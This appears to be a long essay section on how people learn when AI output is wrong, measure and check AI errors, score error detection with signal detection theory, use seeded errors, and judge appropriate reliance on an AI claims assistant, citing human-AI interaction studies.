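An *error boundary* is the line between the cases an AI system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how people learn this boundary. Objects moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended to online workers whether to label each one defective. Workers who accepted a recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that did the task correctly but earned them nothing. The researchers had decided at random what counted as defective, so workers couldn't learn to spot defects themselves and could make money only by working out when Marvin was wrong.

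One worker learned only gradually that Marvin, the AI system, made mistakes on small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override it on those too, and then made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to learn to distrust Marvin on all small circles.

Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, explained all the errors than when it took two, and they earned less as the number of visible features grew. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the rule and none of the others, more workers made the right choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the others, the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

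That last result may understate how much people learned. With those odds, accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the rule earned only one cent on average, so even a worker who knew the rule had little reason to accept. But the researchers had 25 workers in each condition and dropped the bottom quarter of performers to remove spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

The handler has a harder job than Marvin's partners, who found out after every round whether they had chosen correctly. She may never hear that a summary was wrong, because a claimant she wrongly refuses may give up. Her files also differ in far more ways than colour, size and shape. She could work with the assistant for years and learn very little about its error boundary, so an insurer shouldn't assume that experienced users would do well on prediction items.

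With so little feedback, people have to generalise from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did generalise, they did so fairly predictably, and the researchers trained a small model to imitate them.

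Some of these generalisations would be sensible about a person but were wrong about a language model. People who saw Llama-2, one of the models tested, calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it couldn't. It also kept track of which player was in which position in one football puzzle, then failed on another with almost the same wording.

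A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do all arithmetic, one of which can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. People may give the more capable model all their maths problems, and so get more wrong answers from it than from the simpler one. The researchers also compared eight real models by how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems at least 50% likely to be right, but lowest, at 0.379, for a user who requires 99%.

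The 99% result is weaker than it sounds, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the comparison used the model trained to imitate people instead of real people. But the argument holds without these numbers, because improving a tool helps only if its users know where it has improved.

People are also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each read 40 answers from a language model, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each was right. Their discrimination was scored as in *Designing Against Deskilling*, by comparing right answers with wrong ones, with .5 as chance. They scored between .589 and .602 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored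 between .746 and .781. Worker B would score .76 on this measure, counting ties as half.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that matched the model's confidence did help, such as "I am not sure" when the model was unsure. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and participants were instructed not to look anything up for the short-answer questions. An experienced handler with the surgeon's letter in the file should do better.

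The harm from misjudging what a tool can do is clearest in an experiment with consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 people at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's ability, those with AI completed 12% more and worked 25% faster. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. The title refers to the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do, which often doesn't match what people find easy or hard.

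These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their particular failures are not a reliable guide to current weak spots. Ability is still uneven, however. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks on the same data, and that subject matter did not explain the differences. In the claims office, an assistant might therefore be good at extracting treatment dates from a file but bad at estimating from the same file when the claimant will return to work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reported on new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models were strong at coding but weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff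 found none of the designs useful.

There is less recent work on how people learn where these boundaries are. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. The study by Vafa and colleagues would be worth repeating with current models and people who use them every day, since both the models and people's expectations have changed.

### Why answer keys expire

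A prediction item has two answer keys. The first records the facts in the file, such as the shoulder pain beginning in March 2024, and stays correct. The second records whether the assistant got those facts right, and applies only to the version the tester ran.

The second key can go out of date quickly. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

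Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI capabilities. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five. Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. If someone who studies AI progress full time can be out of date in seven weeks, a claims handler's understanding of her AI assistant can also be out of date.

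The pace is better established than the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. People also dispute what the horizons mean for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures for work inside AI companies, counting tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

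Whichever side of that dispute is right, the insurer has to run the assistant on the files again to find out what has changed. METR's figures are a good reason to expect the insurer's answer key to become outdated, but they don't show what the changes are, because progress on software tasks is almost no evidence of how well the assistant reads a doctor's handwriting.

An update can invalidate a key even if the overall success rate stays the same. Suppose a new version of the assistant reads handwriting well and now succeeds on all three files that Worker B rated at 0.3. But it also mixes up letters from different doctors, and it fails on two typed files that it used to get right. It still succeeds on seven files out of ten. If Worker B repeats her old forecasts, which reflected real knowledge of the earlier version, her score goes from 0.154 to 0.394, far worse than Worker A's, which is still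 0.25. A tester who kept the old key would still record her as the best forecaster in the department.

With this problem in mind, Bansal and colleagues asked developers to consider how *backward compatible* an update is, meaning the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, that share is five out of seven. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that people learn over many interactions when to trust a system, so developers should update it in ways that remain compatible with what users have learned. Bansal and colleagues also report that switching to a more accurate but incompatible model can make a person and an AI perform worse together than before.

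An insurer can keep its test current even though it can't control what its vendor changes. It should store each file with its verified facts, and record which version of the assistant produced each result and when. After every update, and at regular intervals in case of unannounced changes, the tester reruns all the files and has the new summaries graded. The version has to stay fixed while people are taking the test. The tester can keep a few files on which the assistant now always succeeds, to catch workers who distrust everything, but will need to replace the rest with new difficult ones.

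The tester can then score the handlers' old forecasts against the new results. If the scores barely change, the handlers still understand the assistant well enough to carry on. If the scores get much worse, as Worker B's did, the handlers need to learn what has changed before they next decide which files to leave unopened. They then need to retake the test with files they haven't seen.

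## Knowing when output needs checking and finding the errors

Knowing which summaries are likely to be wrong helps the handler only if she then finds the errors in them. To do that, she has to choose what to check, check it by a method that could reveal an error, and judge what she finds. She did none of this with the shoulder claim, because she didn't open the surgeon's letter. A colleague might decide that the date matters but check it by rereading the summary, where the wrong date would look just as plausible as before. Someone who opens the right document can still misjudge it. For example, a summary might date a claimant's knee pain to May, while the physiotherapist's letter mentions June. If June is when treatment started, there is nothing to correct, and a handler who changes the date introduces an error.

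### When a check is worth its cost

A check costs time whether or not it finds anything. Let p be the chance that a summary contains a serious error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss she avoids by finding it, and C the cost of the check. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is p × L. If she does, she pays C and still loses L whenever there is an error that she misses, so her expected cost is C + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

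p × d × L > C

Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error, comparing a summary with the original documents finds 80% of them, and the comparison takes €40 of her time. If a wrong decision would cost €5,000, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × €5,000 = €80, so she should make it. If a wrong decision would cost €500, the check is worth only €8 and she should leave it. Handwritten files change the answer again, if we assume that 15% of their summaries are seriously wrong:

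| File | Chance of a serious error | Loss avoided | Value of the check | Worth €40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, large claim | 2% | €5,000 | €80 | Yes |
| Typed, small claim | 2% | €500 | €8 | No |
| Handwritten, large claim | 15% | €5,000 | €600 | Yes |
| Handwritten, small claim | 15% | €500 | €60 | Yes |

Knowing the system's limitations helps here, because a handler who doesn't know about the handwriting problem would treat both small claims alike and be wrong about one of them.

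The rule applies to single checks as well as whole files. Opening the one letter that gives the decisive date takes a minute, which costs about €1. If that check alone would reveal half of the serious errors, it is worth €5 even on a small typed claim, so she should open the letter and skip the rest.

Checking everything is therefore not a sign of competence. On a hundred small typed claims, full comparisons would cost €4,000, avoid about €800 of losses, and use up the hours that the handwritten files need. But a test has to be designed to show this. On the four files in the table, the right choices gain €620 after costs and checking all four gains €588, so someone who checks everything would look nearly perfect. The test needs to include many files that are not worth a full check and give people too little time to check them all.

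The rule is reliable only if the numbers put into it are. A wrong refusal that costs the insurer €500 might leave the claimant unable to pay her rent, and whether the file is worth checking can depend on whether L includes that harm. The handler also can't learn the error rate of files she never opens. She should check a few at random even when the rule doesn't call for it, because the rule includes only the benefit of finding errors today, not the value of what she learns about the assistant.

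### What people say about their checking

Some people describe something close to this rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first condition corresponds to L, and the other two are rough ways to estimate p. Others went by gut feeling.

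The Americans whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed also mentioned the stakes. Some checked work they would send to a client, and others didn't bother because they used AI only for fun. Several objected that an extra step defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A few had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the answers. That could be sensible if they had learned that errors were rare, but someone who keeps missing errors would also come to trust the tool. A quarter of those who answered the question said they compare AI output with other sources, such as search results or websites.

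Knowledge workers give similar accounts. In a 2025 survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, they said they checked AI output against its cited sources or independent ones, according to Kelley and colleagues' summary. They also said that lack of time kept them from thinking critically.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, word the familiar 66% figure as the share of employees using AI at work who *have relied* on its output without evaluating it. Someone who checks nearly everything but once let an email through unchecked counts toward the 66%, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people skip a check.

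### Checking by a method that could reveal the error

Researchers have also started to observe how people check output. The most visible check, questioning the chatbot about its answer, is a weak one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. When an answer contained something checkable and the user replied to it, 28.7% of the replies questioned it, either by asking for support ("Are you sure?") or by disputing it. But in the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of such answers.

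A user who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system that made the claim. If the claims assistant has misread a doctor's handwriting, it may well misread it again. Asking for a source is better if the user then opens it. In Biswas and Lin's records, about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The first figure is probably too high, because the word patterns used to detect these appeals were right only about two-thirds of the time in a small audit. The records also omit anything users did outside the chat, so someone who looked up the answer without mentioning it counts as having accepted it.

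Links to sources only help people who open them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with the system whose references drew the most attention, the students moved the cursor over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. The sample is very small, but the students mostly judged the answers by reading them rather than opening the references, even though they had been told to evaluate accuracy.

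In a larger experiment, reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer, some links and a search panel, and logged what people opened. Four of the answers were wrong. People who saw the plain answers reported using an internet search for 57% of the wrong answers and 48% of the right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They accepted about half of the wrong answers.

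A second group also saw how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning. They checked less overall than the first group, but checked more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Their final answers were about as accurate as the first group's, at roughly 65%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that the display steered people away from independent fact-checking. By the rule above, though, the same accuracy with fewer checks would be a small improvement.

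One participant in the experiment reported checking carefully by web search and felt very confident, but got only half the questions right. Accepting every AI answer would have earned the same score. A layperson may not be able to check answers to medical questions this hard in a few minutes, so the participant may have been right to check but had no method that could work.

None of these studies observed employees doing their own jobs. *Do Employees Double-Check AI?* (Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana, 2026) describes an experiment that would come closer. It puts fabricated citations into a literature review, varies the time pressure, and logs whether people check.

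### The verification burden

Checking output takes time and mental energy even when it finds no errors. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls this effort the "verification burden" in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. She traces the problem to a 1985 paper by David Woods, who observed that automation can take over much of the practical authority for a decision while a person keeps the responsibility, as the claims handler does.

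A meta-analysis of 86 studies found that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read. A handler who writes her own summary is therefore more likely to remember a date that doesn't fit. In another study that Feigh cites, seeing an AI's reasoning helped people catch its mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. In a third, people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more work. The checking rule should therefore subtract the work of fixing a mistake from the loss avoided.

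Feigh also cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial timed whole tasks, so the 19% doesn't isolate time spent checking, and the tools are now out of date. Feigh says such studies don't establish a general verification "tax". The developers' misjudgment of their own time may be the more durable finding, because anyone who uses the checking rule has to estimate C.

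Feigh points out that a writer generally knows when a draft is finished, while a checker doesn't know whether any errors are left to find. The rule gives a rough idea of when to stop checking. Suppose the handler has compared a summary on a €5,000 claim with the originals and found nothing. The chance that it contains a serious error has fallen from 2% to about 0.4%, so a second comparison is worth at most about €16, and she should stop. It is probably worth less, because whatever made her miss an error the first time could make her miss it again.

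### Scoring the ability to find errors

Once a person is looking in the right place, a tester can measure how well she tells errors from correct statements. Counting the errors she finds is not enough, because someone who marks every statement as wrong will find them all. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person distinguishes errors from correct statements and how readily she reports an error. They work for an institute developing a commercial test of AI skill, but this part of their method is standard psychology.

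We can model a reader as feeling some degree of doubt about every statement. Wrong statements cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap because some true statements sound odd and some wrong ones sound fine. The reader calls a statement wrong when her doubt passes a threshold, called the *criterion* (c). *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt for wrong statements and for true ones, in standard deviations.

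A tester calculates both from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of errors the person corrects, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of true statements she changes. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A d′ of 0 means she can't tell wrong statements from true ones at all. A positive c means she is reluctant to call statements wrong, and a negative c means she does so readily. The formulas assume that doubt is normally distributed, with the same variance for true and wrong statements.

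Someone who catches every error has no finite score, because z(1) is infinite. The *log-linear correction* avoids this by adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, and doing the same for false alarms and true statements. Ten hits out of ten errors becomes 10.5 / 11, or 0.955. The tester applies the correction to everyone so that scores stay comparable.

Suppose two candidates for a claims job each check 50 statements from AI summaries against the original documents, and 10 of the statements are wrong. Anna corrects 8 of the errors and alters 4 true statements, while Ben corrects 9 and alters 20.

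| | Errors corrected | True statements altered | H, corrected | FA, corrected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 of 10 | 4 of 40 | 0.773 | 0.110 | 1.98 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 9 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 0.864 | 0.500 | 1.10 | −0.55 |

Ben caught nine errors, more than Anna, but he also changed half of what was right. A tester who counted only caught errors would miss this and rank him higher. If Anna were as ready to make changes as Ben, her d′ implies that she would catch about 98% of the errors, compared with his 86%.

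With only ten errors, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.5, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. The tester can be fairly sure that Ben is much more willing to change statements, since he altered five times as many true ones. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity from several tasks and including true statements that sound surprising, so that the test can also show when a reader is too suspicious.

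### How suspicious should a person be?

Signal detection theory doesn't treat a low false-alarm rate as good in itself. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs:

β* = (share of true statements / share of wrong statements) × (cost of altering a true statement / cost of missing an error)

Each cost is the whole difference between judging that statement correctly and judging it incorrectly. The reader should call a statement wrong when her degree of doubt is at least β* times as likely to come from an error as from a true statement. On the scale used for c, the best criterion is ln(β*)/d′.

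Suppose 2% of the decisive statements in the assistant's summaries are wrong, and querying a true one wastes €40. On a large claim, where missing an error would cost €5,000, β* is 49 × 40 / 5,000, or about 0.39, and the best criterion for someone with Anna's sensitivity is about −0.5. On a small claim, where missing an error would cost €500, β* is 3.9 and the best criterion is about 0.7. Anna's criterion is 0.24, so she queries too few statements on large claims and too many on small ones.

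A tester who wants to judge a person's criterion therefore has to tell that person how bad each kind of mistake is. Otherwise Ben could reasonably say he assumed that missing an error would be a disaster. If missing an error does more than 16 times as much harm as altering a true statement, his answers did less harm than Anna's, despite his lower d′.

### Why testers plant errors

Anna and Ben's ten errors were *seeded errors*, known mistakes that the tester puts into the AI's output to see whether anyone catches them. Seeding helps because natural errors can be rare. If 1% of the assistant's outputs contain an error, a tester who wants 30 natural errors needs about 3,000 outputs. A handler who reads 15 summaries a day would need 200 working days to read them all, and someone else would have to check all 3,000 to find the errors. Even 30 errors give only a rough estimate. If the handler catches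 24 of them, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

Peh and colleagues first tried to plant errors by instructing a language model to state a falsehood about the test materials. It refused every time and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed to the candidate what to look for. They now let the model write its draft normally and use a separate program to insert the errors. They also copy two kinds of error that studies have often found in machine-written summaries: adding something the source doesn't contain and leaving out something important.

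Omissions need separate scoring, because there is no statement for the candidate to mark as wrong. If a summary leaves out an earlier operation on the same shoulder, the tester can only check whether the candidate notices that it is missing.

For years, airports have used *threat image projection* systems, which insert a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was fictional. Airports use the results to monitor staff, and at many airports a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

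Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport where screeners caught 88% of the threats projected into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About a third showed a threat in a physically odd position or in a place where nobody would hide one, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of a bag. A screener could therefore score well by learning to spot badly edited images, without being good at finding real threats.

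The airport score is also only a hit rate, so it can't distinguish an accurate screener from one who flags half of all bags. The insurer would need to avoid both problems. The best source for its seeded errors is the graded runs behind its prediction items, which already contain real mistakes in the assistant's own style.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

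Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the normal work of a hospital screening service. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. The specialists who read them during normal screening missed a much higher percentage of the cancers.

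People miss targets more often when targets are rare, partly because their criterion shifts. They become less willing to say that a target is present, so both hits and false alarms fall. They also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019), a review of research on baggage screening, reports that when targets are rare, people look directly at fewer objects in each image before moving on.

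The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only one of them, adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, increased detection of rare targets. That remedy also produced more false alarms.

If the effect carries over to reading summaries, the handler would catch a smaller share of the assistant's errors as it improved. Fewer errors would still get through in total, since missing 30% of ten errors lets three through, while missing 7% of five hundred lets 35 through. But her hit rate from the assistant's bad early months would overstate the share she catches now. The size of the effect in her job is uncertain, because these experiments used images that people search by eye, while she compares dates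 and diagnoses between documents.

### The objection that seeding changes behaviour

These findings raise a serious objection to seeded errors. In Anna and Ben's test, one statement in five was wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong at work, the test makes people more alert than they are there, and so overstates their usual vigilance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that planted targets change how people search. Participants looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added displays that they knew contained a T, which raised the overall share to 25%. In those blocks, people found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and took longer to decide that a display had no T. A later experiment suggested that this happened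 because people believed Ts were common, not because of the feedback they received.

The objection is right about raw hit rates, and an insurer should never report the hit rate from a test full of errors as the share of real errors its handlers catch. But such a test can still compare people. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found that people who were more accurate with common targets were also more accurate with rare ones. Anna's score may overstate the share of errors she would catch in her daily work, but if everyone's score is too high in the same way, the tester can still rank her against the other candidates.

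Scoring d′ instead of the hit rate helps, but only partly. It accounts for people becoming more reluctant to call something wrong when errors are rare. But people also look at less when they expect to find nothing, and they miss errors in output they haven't read, so d′ can still differ between the test and work. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues found more hits with no rise in false alarms, which they interpret as a change in sensitivity.

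The most convincing reply is to plant fewer errors and hide them in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. The insurer could plant an error in one of every hundred summaries. That would raise the error rate from 1% to 2%, a far smaller change than raising it to 20%.

An insurer might even welcome a change in behaviour if it made handlers catch more real errors. The letter searches offer some support for this, but the benefit was largely limited to the kind of target people had been shown. Planting wrong dates might therefore do little to help handlers notice omitted operations. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) also found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

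Sparse seeding is slow because a handler who reads 15 summaries a day would meet only about three seeded errors a month, and would take ten months to meet 30. A department of 20 handlers would meet about 60 in the first month, enough to estimate how many errors the department catches but not to judge any one person. The insurer would therefore need both a concentrated test to compare individuals and hidden errors to measure how much the department misses in practice. It would also have to remove each seeded error before the decision went out, so that no claimant lost money because of the test.

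## Deciding whether to rely on the system or override it

The handler may have confirmed every date in the summary and still have to judge whether a claimant with a damaged shoulder could do office work, which she can't look up. If she thinks the company should pay but the assistant recommends refusing, she has to decide whether to follow the recommendation or override it.

### Answering twice

In the standard experiment on this choice, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's recommendation, and then keeps or changes the answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this design.

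Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use it to define two measures:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. If the handler first wants to refuse a claim but changes her mind because the assistant correctly recommends paying, her relative AI reliance goes up. If she correctly wants to pay and sticks with that decision when the assistant recommends refusing, her relative self-reliance goes up.

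Neither number means much without the other. Suppose she switches to the assistant's answer in a random 30% of disagreements. Her relative AI reliance will be about 0.3 and her relative self-reliance about 0.7, which looks respectable on its own. When there are only two options to choose from, the measures add up to 1 for anyone who switches equally often after good and bad advice. Only a sum above 1 is evidence that she can tell good advice from bad.

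Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Those who saw only the advice switched after 30% of the right recommendations (a relative AI reliance of 0.30) and 28% of the wrong ones (a relative self-reliance of 0.72), so they barely distinguished between them. The researchers nevertheless read the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, did a little better, switching after 39% of the right recommendations and 31% of the wrong ones.

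Both measures require the first answer. If the assistant's recommendation is on the screen from the start and the handler correctly pays a claim, nobody can tell whether the advice changed her mind or she would have paid anyway. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes an experiment that showed the advice from the start. It defines appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when the AI is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, and notes that this is effectively the same as the accuracy of the person's decisions.

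A similar problem arises when the assistant's recommendation matches the handler's own view. If she already wants to pay, the assistant recommends paying, and she pays, she may have relied on the assistant or on her own judgment, so Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out. Some researchers add more steps to the experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals the AI's prediction and its explanation at different stages, to find out what the explanation adds.

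### A hundred claims

Suppose the handler, working alone, would decide 70 of 100 claims correctly, and the assistant's recommendation is right on 90. Each claim is either paid or refused. The handler's errors are independent of the assistant's, so she is as likely to be wrong on the claims the assistant gets wrong as on the others.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Handler right at first | 63 | 7 |
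| Handler wrong at first | 27 | 3 |

They agree on 66 claims, and 63 of those decisions are right. Everything else depends on the 34 disagreements. Here are four ways she could handle them:

| How she handles disagreements | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Changes rightly in 20 of 27 and holds firm in 5 of 7 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 88 |
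| Makes the right choice every time | 1 | 1 | 97 |

The third handler looks best of the three realistic ones. She listens to most good advice, resists most bad advice, and clearly tells them apart. But she gives two more claimants the wrong decision than a colleague who accepts every recommendation.

This happens because the assistant is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements. The selective handler gets five claims right by keeping her own answer when the assistant is wrong, but she also keeps it in seven cases where the assistant is right. To do better than her colleague while still getting those five right, she would have to switch to the assistant's answer in at least 23 of the 27 cases. In signal detection terms, her sensitivity is decent, meaning she can tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones reasonably well, but her criterion for accepting its answers is too strict for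 an assistant this good.

The most informative cases are scarce, as are natural errors in summaries. The selective handler's relative self-reliance is calculated from only seven claims, and a tester who wanted 30 such cases would need about 430 claims in total.

Researchers usually get around this by choosing cases where the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86% of reviews, but they selected the test reviews so that it was right on only half. Participants were right on about 55% of the test reviews before they saw any advice. They ignored a lot of good advice, which Schemmer and colleagues call severe under-reliance. But someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore all of it, because participants were right more often than the AI on those reviews.

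### What makes reliance appropriate?

Did the colleague who always follows the assistant rely on it appropriately? One argument that she didn't goes like this:

1. A person relies appropriately when she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice.
2. In seven claims, her own first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong.
3. She followed the assistant in all seven.
4. Therefore she over-relied on it seven times.

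The opposing argument begins with what she could have known:

1. She has to choose before anyone knows who is right, so we should judge her choice on the information she had.
2. Nothing in the files told her which disagreements were the seven and which were the 27.
3. Whenever they disagree, then, the assistant has a 79% chance of being right.
4. A wrong payment and a wrong refusal are equally bad.
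5. Therefore following the assistant was the best choice every time, including the seven times it turned out badly.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls these two standards *outcome-graded* and *strategy-graded* reliance. The arguments use the same figures but start from different premises. I would not blame a doctor for prescribing the drug with the best odds when it fails one patient, and for the same reason I would not blame the handler.

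The second argument's other premises may still be false. The fourth is doubtful for insurance, because a wrong refusal can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent. When the assistant recommends refusing a claim that the handler would pay, the handler should override it if a wrong refusal does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong payment (27 / 7). This assumes that the 79% holds for refusals too. The second premise is probably false in this office, because handwritten files are riskier.

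Schemmer and colleagues' measures grade reliance by outcome, but their own view doesn't fully fit that approach. They accept that if the AI's errors are random, people should always follow it when it is better than they are on average. They treat a score of 1 on both measures as a theoretical goal, and call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. By that definition, neither the selective handler (88) nor her colleague (90) relies on the assistant appropriately, because the assistant alone gets 90.

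### How much people rely and how well they choose

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to calculate the strategy-graded standard. It defines a person's *reliance level* as how often she goes with the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, draws the right conclusions from it, and picks the answer with the better expected result. A person over-relies if her level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower.

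How often a person follows an AI reveals little by itself about the quality of her decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. She could be right anywhere from a third of the time, if she overrides the AI only when it is right, to all of the time, if she overrides it only when it is wrong.

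Guo and colleagues therefore divide a person's losses into two parts, using four scores:

- B is the person's actual score.
- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- R₀ is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does.

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

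Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the only useful clue in the 34 disagreements is whether the file is handwritten. The assistant is right on all 22 typed files but on only five of the 12 handwritten ones. An ideal handler would follow it on the typed files and trust herself on the rest, which gives 63 + 22 + 7 = 92 correct decisions. Her reliance level is 22 out of 34, the share of disagreements in which she follows the assistant.

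The selective handler also follows the assistant 22 times, in 20 cases where it is right and two where it is wrong. She relies on it exactly as often as she should, so her reliance loss is zero. Her score of 88 is four claims below the ideal 92, and all four are discrimination loss. Her colleague follows the assistant 34 times and loses two claims, both from relying too much. Dividing these losses by R − R₀, which is 2 here, gives a discrimination loss of 2 for the selective handler and a reliance loss of 1 for her colleague.

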